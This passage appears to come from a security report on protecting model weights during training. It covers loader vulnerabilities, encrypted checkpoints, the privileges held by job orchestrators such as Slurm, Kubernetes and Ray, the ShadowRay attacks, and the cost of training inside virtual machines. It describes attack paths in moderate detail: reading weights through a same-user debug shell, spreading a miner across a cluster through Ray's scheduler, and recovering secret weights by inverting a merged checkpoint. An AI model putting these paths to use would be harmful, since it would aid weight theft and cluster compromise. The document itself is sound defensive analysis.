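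The restricted reader has failed twice. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run code even with `weights_only` switched on. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record in an open vulnerability database, dates its publication to 18 April 2025 and gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had called this mode safe and that people used it for that reason.

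A second bug followed nine months later. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reports that the restricted reader fails to check some instructions and some of the information about stored tensors, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. The bug was rated 8.8 for severity, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the first without it. Both bugs suggest that an interpreter for a general format stays hard to secure even after its developers restrict what it accepts.

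Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no executable instructions. The file starts with a short plain-text JSON header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, followed by the raw numbers. To load the file, a program needs to parse the header, check that the positions lie inside the file, and copy bytes. The loader could still have bugs, but it has far less code to get wrong.

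Safetensors can't store arbitrary Python objects, which is why some teams keep using pickle. A lab can split the checkpoint instead. The weight process saves the tensors in a format like safetensors, and the research script saves its own state, such as its position in the dataset, in a separate file that is opened only inside that script's sandbox. Orbax already treats the parameters, the optimizer state and the dataset position as separate parts that a program can load individually.

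### Repositories that ship code with their weights

A safe tensor format doesn't help if the model comes with Python files that the loader runs. New architectures often need such files, because a configuration file can't describe a new kind of attention layer. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) counted the repositories on five model-hosting sites that had a tag for custom code or a file that the loading libraries run automatically, identified by its name. It reports around 45,000, although the five counts add up to 46,097. Hugging Face had 36,697 of them, or 1.7% of its 2.1 million models.

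Hugging Face's loading library runs the code in these repositories only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. But Siddiq and colleagues read forum discussions in which some developers believed the option only permitted loading a description of the model.

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, and the researchers traced which of them could run while a model loads. They scanned those 67,009 files with four tools:

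- Bandit, which looks for insecure habits in Python code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories. Most of its warnings concerned assert statements, which are rarely dangerous.
- Semgrep, which matches risky patterns, flagged 4.6%. About two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe loading of data, mostly through pickle.
- CodeQL, which follows data through a program, flagged 5.2%, nearly always for comparing secrets in a way that could reveal them through timing.
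- YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware, matched 7.0%, but most matches only identified a file format.

The malware scanners that Hugging Face uses found no malware in the code that runs at loading, though static scanners can miss disguised malicious code. The study is therefore evidence of a lot of careless code and ample opportunity for attacks, but not of widespread attacks. None of the five sites ran custom code in a full sandbox.

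An AI lab uses these repositories when it fine-tunes an open model, compares its own model with one, or uses one as a judge. A researcher who loads such a model under an account that can also read the lab's checkpoints gives the repository's author the same access. The lab should load outside models in a microVM that has no credentials for checkpoint storage, and use the same microVM to convert any models it wants to keep into a plain tensor format.

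### Encrypting each shard before it leaves

For its own models, the lab can arrange the path so that only the weight process ever handles plaintext:

1. The weight process copies its shard from the accelerator into pinned buffers that no other process can open.
2. It encrypts the shard with a new random key and writes the ciphertext to a second set of buffers, which it shares with the uploader.
3. It overwrites the plaintext copy.
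4. It encrypts the random key so that only the lab's key server can recover it, and stores the result in the file's header. It signs the header.
5. The uploader, which runs as a different user, sends the ciphertext to storage and retries when the storage is slow.
6. To load the checkpoint, a program must pass attestation before the key server releases the key. The program then checks the signature and decrypts the shard in its own memory.

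If step 4 uses a public key, a weight process can write new checkpoints without being able to open old ones. The uploader and a storage administrator can still delete or delay a checkpoint, but they can't read one. In principle, encryption doesn't slow training, because it can write its output straight into the uploader's buffers without an extra copy.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the safetensors file format to encrypt each tensor with its own key. It then encrypts those keys with a master key, which a key server can withhold until the requesting machine meets the conditions written in the file. Tensor names and shapes stay readable so that existing tools can still list a model's contents, and a signature protects this information against changes.

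The format is meant for distributing models to customers, so a lab would have to tighten its loader in three ways. The loader treats a file without encryption fields as an ordinary safetensors file, so an attacker could swap the real checkpoint for an unsigned one. The weight process should refuse files without these fields. The loader also fetches the key for checking signatures from an address in the header, which an attacker could change to point to a different key. The lab should build the right key into the loader. Finally, an old, correctly signed checkpoint still passes every check, so the lab needs a separate signed record of which checkpoint is the latest.

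The loader also has to parse the header before it can check the signature stored there, so an attacker with access to storage can feed it malformed text. A lab could put the signature at a fixed position and use it to check the raw bytes before parsing. It could also run the parser in a small sandboxed process that returns only a list of names, shapes and positions. The weight process would then check that every position lies within the file and that no two tensors overlap.

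Zhu and Li's library decrypts the weights into ordinary Python objects, so the loader should run in the process that holds the weights, with no research code in it.

### What encryption adds to a save

Spread over 1,000 hosts, a 12 TB checkpoint comes to 12 GB per host. At an assumed 5 GB per second of encryption on each host, that takes

12 GB / 5 GB per second = 2.4 seconds.

The assumed rate is somewhat cautious. Zhu, Li and their co-workers encrypted a tensor of about 300 MiB with AES-GCM in 0.0458 seconds, or roughly 6.9 GB per second, and NVIDIA's confidential mode reaches about 10 GB per second. At 6.9 GB per second, the 12 GB would take 1.7 seconds.

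The software around the cipher can add more time than the cipher itself. In PyTorch tests by Zhu, Li and colleagues, saving an encrypted model took about 62% longer than saving a plain one. For the 300 MiB tensor, most of the extra time went into first copying the data to a new buffer, which took 0.1654 seconds, 3.6 times as long as encrypting it. At those speeds, copying and encrypting 12 GB would take about 8 seconds. The design above avoids the copy by encrypting from one buffer into the other.

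Real saves take much longer than either figure. ByteDance took 200 seconds on average to save a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs to shared storage, and Orbax took 173 seconds to save a 405-billion-parameter model. Adding 2.4 seconds to a 200-second write lengthens it by 1.2%. Training doesn't wait for the encryption if it runs in the background. Encryption would also cut the time plaintext spends in host memory from minutes to seconds.

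Encryption takes longer for jobs that put more data on each machine. At one stage of FlashNext-RL's development, a save copied about 940 GiB per machine. Encrypting that at 5 GB per second would take 202 seconds, nearly three times the 70 seconds it took to save to the local disk. The host would have to encrypt several shards in parallel on different cores, which are also used to load data. Frequent saves also raise the load. Beam wrote a 7.7 TB checkpoint every 250 steps in pretraining but a 14.5 TB one every two steps during reinforcement learning.

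Loading matters less because it happens rarely. In one restart that Reflection timed, reading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed training step. If decryption doubled the reading time, the restart would take 11.8% longer. Doubling is a realistic worst case for current software. In Zhu and Li's test, loading an encrypted 32-billion-parameter model through NumPy, a Python library for arrays, took 95 seconds instead of 41. On a single tensor, decryption took only 14% of the time and copying took the rest.

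### Conversion, quantization and merging

A checkpoint saved from 8 GPUs doesn't fit a job that runs on 6, because each GPU then needs a different slice of every matrix. Wan and colleagues found that jobs on ByteDance's platform needed a checkpoint in a different layout about 190 times a day over six months. The six-month totals were 1,870 for resuming pretraining, 13,080 for moving a model to another stage of training, and 19,844 for evaluation.

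ByteDance used to adapt a script for each case, which downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result. These jobs took an average of 10 minutes for evaluation and 31 minutes for resuming pretraining. Each script had access to the complete weights and left another full copy in storage. ByteCheckpoint, the replacement, rearranges the data while loading it, so the training or evaluation job reads the slices it needs directly from the original files. ByteDance adopted it for speed, but it also eliminates these scripts, which needed plaintext weights.

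Encryption complicates the slicing, because a loader has to decrypt and verify a whole encrypted chunk before it can trust any part of it. If the chunks match the slices, the loader doesn't have to decrypt data it won't use. Gaffney and colleagues found that loading a 70-billion-parameter model in a new layout took 13.4 seconds instead of 45.2 when the file had smaller chunks, with a target size of 32 MiB. A 12 TB checkpoint would have about 358,000 chunks of that size. Their keys and checksums would take up about 90 MB if each chunk needed the 0.25 KB of extra data that CryptoTensors stores for each encrypted tensor.

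Exporting weights for an inference server is another conversion. FlashNext-RL's first version gathered the whole 225 GiB model in one host's memory before writing it. A later version passes the layers through a small pool of buffers and writes them in the background, which cut the whole checkpoint step to 102 seconds, from 307 in an intermediate version. The later version also exposes the weights less, because no machine has to hold the complete model in main memory.

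Quantization needs the trained values, so it can't run outside the boundary. But most quantization jobs apply a known method with different settings. A lab can sign one program that reads an encrypted checkpoint and writes an encrypted one, and let researchers supply the number of bits and the list of layers. The output needs at least as much protection as the input, because a smaller copy is quicker to steal.

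Merging adds a fine-tuned adapter to its base model or averages several checkpoints. The arithmetic is simple enough for a signed program or a checked graph, but the result has to inherit the strictest protection of anything that went into it. Suppose a researcher may download public models and asks for a blend of a public model P and a secret model S:

M = 0.99 · P + 0.01 · S

A researcher could save a checkpoint M that is a weighted average of 99% public weights P and 1% secret weights S. If the lab treats M as a public model because it is 99% public, the researcher can compute S = (M − 0.99 · P) / 0.01 and recover the secret weights, apart from rounding errors.

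### Researchers who want a local copy

Researchers often ask for the checkpoint file because it is the easiest thing to work with, but many need only its structure. Someone writing code to load a checkpoint, convert it or split it across GPUs can test the code on a file with the same names, shapes and number types but random values. Orbax can build a description of this structure, called an abstract checkpoint, from a checkpoint's metadata without loading the weights. The lab can share the description without a key, but it should stay on the lab's own network because layer names and shapes reveal the architecture.

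Other researchers want to inspect the weights, for example to check whether one layer's values have grown unusually large. A signed program can return norms and histograms for every layer, which use a few kilobytes of the researcher's daily allowance. A whole matrix usually won't fit, since 34 MB is more than three days of a 10 MB allowance. The lab should approve requests for a whole matrix only when they name the matrix and give a reason. The lab can allow unrestricted local copies of small models that researchers train from scratch on their own sandboxed GPUs, unless those models were trained on outputs or weights from the protected model.

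## Job orchestrators and the privileges they hold

Encryption stops the people who run the storage from reading a checkpoint, but an orchestrator still has to start the weight process on hundreds or thousands of machines and restart it when a machine fails. The orchestrator never needs to read the weights itself, but it needs permission to start code on the machines that hold them, and that code can often read the weights.

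### What each system runs on a machine

Slurm's central controller sends each job to slurmd, a daemon that runs on every machine. The daemon runs as root, the Linux superuser, because it has to start processes for any user. For each job it starts a helper, which sets the job's limits and switches to the researcher's account before running their script. Administrators can add scripts that run as root before and after each job. Many installations authenticate Slurm's messages with MUNGE, which uses a secret key shared by every machine in the cluster. An attacker who becomes root on one machine can therefore forge messages from any user.

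A Kubernetes user sends a description of a pod to a central API server. The scheduler assigns the pod to a machine, where an agent called the kubelet, which normally runs as root, has the container software start it. In the description, the user can request a privileged container, which can do nearly everything that root on the host can do, or a setting that lets the pod see all the host's processes. Kubernetes allows both unless the operators turn on a policy that forbids them.

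GPU support adds more privileged code to a Kubernetes cluster. A plug-in on every GPU machine reports that machine's GPUs to Kubernetes. Administrators often install the plug-in with NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which can also install the driver from a privileged container. Anyone who can change the images or specs of the plug-in or driver pods can run privileged code on every GPU machine in the cluster.

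Ray, a Python framework for spreading work over many machines, often runs on top of Slurm or Kubernetes. When a researcher calls a Python function marked as remote, Ray packs it with cloudpickle, an extended form of pickle, and sends it to a worker process on one of the machines, which unpacks and runs it. Ray Jobs, a separate interface, accepts a shell command over HTTP. According to Ray's security documentation, the dashboard, Ray Jobs and the remote client each give complete access to the cluster and the machines under it. Ray doesn't isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another and, according to the documentation, doesn't distinguish between running a tuning experiment and installing a rootkit.

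| System | Agent on each machine | Agent's rights | Who can make it start code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | slurmd | Root | Users, under their own accounts; the controller, under any account |
| Kubernetes | kubelet, GPU plug-in | Usually root | Anyone who may create pods, within the cluster's policy; the API server |
| Ray | raylet | The account that started Ray, sometimes root | Without authentication, anyone who can reach the cluster's ports |

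### Reading the weights without an exploit

Suppose a training job runs under an account called train, and the weight process has just copied its shard to host memory for a checkpoint. An attacker has stolen the login of a researcher who is allowed to use that account. Slurm lets the owner of a running job start another step on the same machines, and researchers use this to open a shell and find out why a job is slow. The attacker does the same, and slurmd starts the shell as train. Linux may let that shell read the weight process's memory because both run as the same user.

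Some Linux distributions let a process read another process's memory only if it is an ancestor of that process. An attacker who controls Slurm's controller or has the MUNGE key can usually get around this restriction by starting a job step as root. In Kubernetes, the attacker can run a command inside the training container or place a privileged pod on the same machine. Ray's workers normally share one account, so every task on the machine starts with the same access as a shell running under that account.

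None of this requires a bug, and in the logs it looks like ordinary debugging.

### The vulnerability that Ray's maintainers dispute

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was that the job interface had no login, so anyone who could connect to port 8265 on the cluster's head node could run code there. The US government's National Vulnerability Database labels its entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), "Disputed" because Anyscale denied that the missing login was a vulnerability.

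Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run code remotely. Anyone who can send requests to the dashboard is already allowed to run any code through it, so a bug that lets them do so gives them no new power. By this reasoning, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and operators have to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. Anyscale had not added a login because it feared users would rely on a "facade of security", but it promised one in a later release as an extra layer of protection.

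The argument is sound for a cluster on a closed network, but Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, objected that many clusters weren't on one. Popular deployment templates made the dashboard listen on every network interface, and the industry experts Oligo asked hadn't known that the job interface existed. The dispute also meant that scans could miss the vulnerability, because many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries.

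Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, from March 2024, reports hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, at organizations including medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. Most of the clusters already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which give an attacker a remote command line. Many clusters ran as root, and the job histories showed that attackers had repeatedly printed the machines' password hashes. Oligo also found that attackers could reach database passwords, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack.

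Oligo warned that the attackers could have stolen models, but showed no case in which they had. Its claim that the campaign had lasted at least seven months is also weak. The first miner it found dated from 21 February 2024. It based the earlier start date, 5 September 2023, on how long an associated internet address had been accepting connections. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, also gives September 2023 as the start, but cites Oligo for it.

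Anyscale called the affected clusters misconfigured in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* and released a tool that checks for open ports. It acknowledged that a clean result doesn't prove a cluster is closed, because a firewall may forward traffic to the cluster from an outside port that the tool doesn't test.

### The 2025 campaign

The attacks resumed on a larger scale. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, Oligo, 18 November 2025) describes attackers who used Ray's own scheduler to spread. A malicious job retrieved a list of all live machines from Ray and submitted one task pinned to each, so a single unauthenticated request reached the whole cluster. The attackers used only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. Ray's dashboard showed one GPU as idle while a hidden miner was apparently using it.

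Oligo reported the attackers' account to GitLab, which removed it on 5 November. The attackers reappeared on GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked them a week later, but they had a new account within two hours. Some evidence suggests they had been active since September 2024.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and the number of compromised servers is unknown. A caption in their report puts the growth at tenfold, which doesn't fit the other two figures.

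The evidence of theft is again stronger for credentials than for models. The attackers extracted database passwords from the settings of running jobs. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, and one server had an attached network drive holding 240 GB of source code, models and datasets. On some machines Lumelsky and Elbaz found model weights in pickle files, which the attackers could have copied. Miners can make money from any GPU, so these attackers may not have cared about the weights, but a state that wanted them would have had the same access.

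### Two years to a login

Anyscale added the promised login in Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025. Saglam (2025) explains in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that every component now checks requests for a secret token and drops those without it. Traffic within a machine, such as connections to Ray's shared object store, is exempt. The announcement called the feature opt-out, but in 2.52.0 it was off unless the operator set an environment variable.

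That default reopened the dispute. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* listed it as a separate flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to NVD, VulnCheck's entry arrived on 26 November 2025, and VulnCheck withdrew it six days later at the request of the CVE programme, which assigns vulnerability numbers. The entry was withdrawn on the grounds that it described no valid vulnerability under Ray's own security model and overlapped with the 2023 entry. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified in August 2026, still marks the original as disputed.

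Meanwhile, another flaw weakened the case for relying on a trusted network. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page or advertisement reach Ray on the computer of a developer who opened it. Ray had tried to block requests from browsers by checking how they identified themselves, but Firefox and Safari could evade the check. The browser ran on the developer's machine, inside the trusted network. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

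Ray's developers have since turned the login on by default, for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61, according to Ray's guide to token authentication. This should stop the kind of mass attack that Oligo found, since a stranger on the internet won't have the token.

Ray's token authentication protects much less against a researcher's own code. All machines and clients in a cluster share one token, which doesn't expire. Ray stores it by default as plain text in the user's home directory, where a malicious package inside any job can read it and use it to submit further jobs to every machine. The guide advises against putting the token in an environment variable, where other code can read it, but Ray's instructions for Kubernetes describe an operator program that puts it there automatically. Clusters on Kubernetes can instead check each user's Kubernetes permissions.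 This distinguishes between people, but anyone with access can still run any code.

### Pickled messages between inference workers

Inference servers have a similar weakness on a smaller scale. A large model runs across several worker processes, often on several machines, and a scheduler process sends each worker the next batch of requests. ZeroMQ's Python library, which is commonly used for these messages, has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one call. Because loading a pickle can run code, anyone who can send messages to a worker that uses this function can take over that worker, which has the weights.

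In 2025, the vLLM project disclosed two such flaws in its popular open-source inference engine. CVE-2025-32444 was in the engine's connection to Mooncake, a system that moves cached results between servers. The sockets listened on all network interfaces and unpickled whatever arrived. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. CVE-2025-30165 affected models spread over several machines. The secondary machines unpickled messages from the primary, so an attacker who controlled the primary could run code on all the others. The project did not patch the second flaw because it affected only an older engine that was off by default.

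Meta's Llama Stack and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM had related flaws, which the companies fixed differently. NVIDIA added an authentication code to each message, which stops outsiders but not a compromised process that holds the key. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, so messages could no longer contain code.

If a lab moves its scheduler out of the weight process, only a fix like Meta's, which removes pickle, is enough. The scheduler is a legitimate sender, so its messages would pass any authentication check. If the weight process unpickles them, the scheduler can run code in the process that holds the weights, which defeats the separation. The few numbers that describe a batch don't need pickle, and a small parser can check them.

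### Starting only signed jobs

The same reasoning applies to the orchestrator. It should be able to ask for a job that somebody has already approved, but not supply the code. The sequence could be:

1. A build service packs the reviewed program into an image. It signs a job description that contains the image's hash, the command and its arguments, the environment variables, the devices and files the job may use, the permitted number of machines, the checkpoint it may open, and an expiry date.
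2. The orchestrator chooses machines and a starting time, and forwards the description unchanged.
3. A small agent on each machine checks the signature and the expiry date, and confirms that no other job is running there.
4. The agent fetches the image, compares its hash and starts it.
5. The key server checks the machine's attestation and the job description, then releases a key for that one checkpoint. The job's other credentials expire when it ends.
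6. After the job, the agent clears host and accelerator memory.

An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can still delay jobs, stop them or start approved ones at odd times. Each job's description has to cover environment variables because, in the container toolkit flaw, a single variable let an attacker use NVIDIA's own set-up program to compromise the host. The description also needs an expiry date, or the attacker could start an old signed image with bugs that have since been fixed.

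The check has to happen on the machine that runs the job. Many Kubernetes clusters verify image signatures, but they often do so when the API server accepts a pod, so an attacker who controls that server can skip the check. The rule also has to cover commands sent to a running job. Versions of Kata Containers for confidential computing let the job's owner attach a policy that makes the agent inside the virtual machine refuse such commands. A request to open a shell then fails even if it comes from the cluster's administrator.

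Slurm and Kubernetes can adapt to this, since both start jobs from a written description. A Slurm controller outside the boundary could pass signed descriptions to the agent, with no slurmd on the weight machines. Ray fits badly because its programs send new functions to the workers while the job runs, and a signature made at the start can't cover them. A lab could keep Ray for data processing, reward code and small experiments, and run only fixed programs on the weight machines. Ray's documentation supports this split because it tells operators to use separate clusters for workloads that need isolation from each other. Research clusters should also have separate accounts, keys and image stores from the weight machines, or a token stolen from either would give access to the other.

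### Debugging, scaling and restarts

Live debugging is affected most. When one accelerator out of thousands stops responding, the rest wait for it, and an engineer normally logs in, attaches a debugger and looks at where the program is stuck. The engineer's shell could read the weights, so the agent has to refuse it. A signed diagnostic program can instead return the names of the functions each process is running, with line numbers, which often identifies the problem. It must leave out variable values, since some may be tensors. Operators also have to turn off or encrypt core dumps, the files Linux can write when a program crashes, because they contain a copy of the process's memory.

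If engineers need a real shell, the agent can first stop the job and clear the machine's memory. The machine then has to pass attestation again before it rejoins the cluster. Clearing the memory also destroys the state the engineers wanted to see, so they have to reproduce the fault on random weights. A fault that appears once in six weeks may not reappear.

Elastic scaling, which adds or removes machines while a job runs, needs a signed range of machine counts, such as 900 to 1,000, instead of a fixed number. Each new machine must prove its identity before the others send it any weights. Ray's launcher is much looser because the head node copies the cluster's token to every worker it launches, including those its autoscaler adds later.

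Restarts get slightly slower if the approval is automatic, and much slower if it isn't. Suppose a job on 1,000 machines fails every three hours. Checking the signature takes well under a millisecond. Hashing a 20 GB image at 2 GB per second takes 10 seconds, and a key server that handles 100 machines per second needs another 10. Together these add

20 / 10,800 = 0.19%

to the running time. If a person had to approve every restart and took 15 minutes, the job would lose 8.3%. The lab should therefore approve restarts in advance, for the same description and the latest checkpoint. A fast restart that leaves the weights in the memory of the surviving machines also conflicts with step 6, so the agent has to treat it as a continuation of the same job.

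### What operators have reported doing

Google and Apple have publicly described parts of this. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg checks that code has been reviewed and built by a trusted system before it runs on Borg, the company's internal cluster manager. It allows emergency exceptions but records them for later review. Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models for iPhone and Mac users. These servers have no remote shells or interactive debugging tools, and only predefined logs and measurements can leave each machine. Both examples concern user data, and Apple's servers run finished models, which need far less debugging than a training run.

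The reported measures for Ray mostly control who can connect. Anyscale's hosted clusters had authentication, while the open-source version didn't. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes network isolation, authentication and access control that its OpenShift AI platform applies to every Ray cluster, so researchers can't forget to set them up. According to Anyscale's announcement, versions 1.6 and 1.7 of KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes, add network rules and certificates that machines use to identify themselves to each other. These measures would have prevented the attacks that Oligo found, but any authorised researcher could still run any code on the cluster.

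Anthropic's loader for confidential inference, which runs only signed programs, is the closest example of signed jobs running near model weights. No AI developer appears to have published an account of training a frontier model with signed job descriptions and without shell access, so the restart estimate above uses assumed speeds.

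## What cloud GPU virtual machines show about the cost for distributed training

Developers have used hardware isolation in large training runs for much longer than they have used signed jobs. Cloud companies rent out GPU servers as virtual machines, each with its own operating system on top of the provider's hypervisor, and developers train large models inside them. Several companies have compared the speed of these virtual machines with that of bare-metal servers, whose operating systems run directly on the hardware.

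### Models trained in virtual machines and on bare metal

IBM trained Granite language models in virtual machines on Vela, a cluster in its public cloud. Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) explain in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* that bare metal is usually fastest, but that virtual machines let IBM's staff move servers between training and inference within minutes. One job on Vela trained a 20-billion-parameter Granite model on 768 GPUs. For its largest models, IBM built a separate cluster on its own premises.

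The largest documented case is a run of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Microsoft Azure's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* describes training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 10,752 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 1,344 virtual machines. The run started from a saved checkpoint and lasted four minutes, so it tested the machines at full scale without producing a new model. In the 2026 round, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark*, Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 newer GPUs. That run probably also used virtual machines, since Microsoft rents out similar systems that way.

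Other developers use bare metal. CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results* advertises bare-metal speed and claims that the company's clusters power some of the largest language models in development. Midjourney is expanding there to train its next image and video models, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. None of these accounts describes how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its most capable models. The evidence therefore supports training on about 10,000 GPUs in virtual machines, at least for short runs, but is weaker for runs that last months.

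### What distributed training needs from the machine

Thousands of GPUs have to exchange gradients and partial results many times per step. Over ordinary TCP networking, data goes from the GPU to main memory, through the operating system, and out through the network card. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving either operating system. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory, so the data never passes through main memory.

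Gershon and colleagues compared direct transfers with TCP on 1,024 GPUs that were adding up values across the whole group. For 8 MB messages, direct transfers reached 2 GB per second and TCP reached 0.2. For messages of 500 MB or more, direct transfers reached 20 to 30 GB per second, while TCP levelled off at about 6. A virtual machine that allowed only TCP would therefore make communication several times slower.

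The communication software also needs an accurate description of the server's layout. A modern GPU server has several network cards and switches, and each GPU sits closer to some cards than to others. If the virtual machine lists these devices without showing how they are connected, the software may send data over longer paths than necessary. IBM's virtual machines performed poorly at first, partly for this reason. After IBM's engineers exposed the real layout and changed settings in the firmware, the hypervisor, the network cards and the guest, network performance rose by a factor of 2 to 10.

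Network cards also need pinned memory, which the host may not move while a device is using it. Alibaba's cloud runs customers' containers in microVMs, and its host pinned all of a container's memory before the container could start. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Alibaba Stellar* that this typically took 390 seconds for 1.6 TB. The delay occurs each time a training job starts, so a lab that restarts a large job after every hardware failure would face it many times.

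Finally, the GPUs need to reach each exchange at about the same time. A hypervisor can interrupt a guest's processors at arbitrary moments, and in a job with thousands of workers, some are nearly always waiting for the last to arrive.

### Giving the guest direct access to the network

Device passthrough can give a virtual machine its own network card, just as it gives it a GPU, but cloud servers usually need to share a card among several virtual machines. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes SR-IOV, the standard method for dividing a card. One physical function manages the card, and several virtual functions each act as a separate card with its own queues and address-translation state. The host assigns one virtual function to each guest, which then sends data without calling the hypervisor.

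The remaining difficulty is that a guest doesn't know where its memory really is. When a training program asks to send a buffer, three parties each hold part of the answer:

1. The guest's driver gives the card a table that translates the program's addresses into what the guest believes are physical addresses.
2. The card asks the IOMMU for the real physical address.
3. The card stores the reply in its own translation cache, so that it doesn't have to ask again for the same page.
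4. The card sends the request with the real address, and the switch inside the server can pass it straight to the GPU.

The cache makes direct transfers fast only while the addresses in use fit in it. In Alibaba's experience, such a cache holds tens of thousands of pages. With 30,000 entries, it would cover 120 MB using 4 KB pages, a small fraction of a GPU's memory, or 60 GB using 2 MB pages. Lu and colleagues tested the worst case, with 4 KB pages on a 200-gigabit card, and throughput fell from 190 gigabits per second to 170 for messages above 2 MB and to about 150 above 32 MB. Large pages reduce this loss, and IBM turned them on in both the host and the guest.

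Alibaba replaced virtual functions with its own network card and software, Stellar. The card stores final addresses in its much larger main table and records whether each belongs to a GPU, so it no longer depends on the small cache. Stellar also pins memory only when a device first uses it, which cut the start-up time of a 1.6 TB container from 305 seconds to 20 in a test. Requests to open a connection or register memory go through the host, which can apply security rules, while data moves directly between the guest and the card. Similarly, bulk data never passes through OpenSSH's monitor.

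These shortcuts enlarge the trusted computing base. Once a card marks an address as already translated, the request can reach the GPU without another IOMMU check, so the host has to trust the card's firmware. Stellar requires even more trust because all its virtual devices share a single identifier on the server's internal bus, and an IOMMU normally uses that identifier to tell devices apart. Alibaba therefore relies on the card's own access rules and the host driver to keep customers apart.

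Outdated address mappings can also send a GPU's reads to the wrong device. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which Stellar mapped memory for the GPU in 2 MiB blocks, while a control register of the network card took up only 4 KiB, so a block mapped for the GPU could also include the register. When a program later reused the register's address for a queue of GPU commands, the old mapping remained, and the GPU's reads went to the network card. This caused a crash, which Alibaba fixed by moving the register to a separate address range. A similar mistake at the edge of a guest's memory could expose someone else's data.

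### Virtual and bare-metal servers compared

The best evidence comes from people who ran the same workload both ways:

| Source | Hardware and scale | Workload | Effect of the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershon and colleagues | One server with 8 A100s | Machine-translation model | 140,000 words per second instead of 147,000, or 5% less |
| Gershon and colleagues | The same | BERT, Megatron, T5 and small CUDA programs | From slightly faster to 5% slower |
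| Gershon and colleagues | Two servers with 8 A100s each | Translation model and other training jobs | Generally less than 5% slower |
| Lu and colleagues | 256 GPUs with Stellar cards | Five language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters | Training times nearly identical |
| Microsoft Azure, against NVIDIA | 10,752 H100s | GPT-3 in MLPerf Training | About 2% longer |

IBM's virtual machines sometimes outperformed bare metal because they were configured to use large memory pages and the bare-metal machines weren't. Ordinary settings can easily change a gap of a few percent.

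The Azure comparison has the most GPUs but the weakest controls. NVIDIA ran its own submission on bare metal and finished in 3.92 minutes, so the 2% gap is less than five seconds. Different companies tuned the two clusters, which were in different buildings, and differences in tuning could hide part of the virtualization overhead or exaggerate it. NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* confirms the 2% gap.

Alibaba's comparison is better controlled because both kinds of container used the same servers and the same network cards. Lu and colleagues also placed the GPUs at random across two network segments to make communication harder. But they published the result as a chart without percentages, and Alibaba built the network card and sells the service. On a standard Nvidia ConnectX-7 network card, with virtual functions and an encapsulation layer that separates customers' traffic, small messages took 7%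 longer and large ones lost 9% of their bandwidth.

Alibaba also claims that Stellar speeds up training by as much as 14%, but that figure comes from a test on 1,024 GPUs in ordinary containers, so it doesn't measure virtualization. In that test, Stellar spread each connection's traffic over 128 network paths, while its rival used one. When Alibaba placed the communicating GPUs close together, the average gain was 0.72%.

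Vendors also submit results from virtual machines without a bare-metal equivalent to compare against. Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0* reports the fastest time among 11 submissions for training Llama 3.1 8B on one server with eight B300 GPUs. On 72 GPUs of a related type, Nebius' three results were 0.8 to 3.1% slower than the fastest. The submissions differ in more than virtualization, but Nebius would have been unlikely to rank this high if virtualization slowed training substantially. After an earlier round of single-server inference tests, Nebius claimed that its virtual machines lost no speed because each one received the physical GPUs and network adapters instead of virtual versions. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an outside review of GPU clouds, found in initial tests that the claim seemed to hold. It also reports that customers want easier access to hardware performance counters inside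 virtual machines, which matters to anyone who tunes GPU kernels.

### One server and a thousand servers

On one server, virtualization mostly slows CPU work and the set-up of transfers, while the GPU's arithmetic runs at its usual speed. If every server is 2% slower in the same way, a step on 1,000 servers is also 2% slower. The 0 to 5% slowdown that IBM measured on one machine would therefore apply to any number of machines, as long as the extra time is steady.

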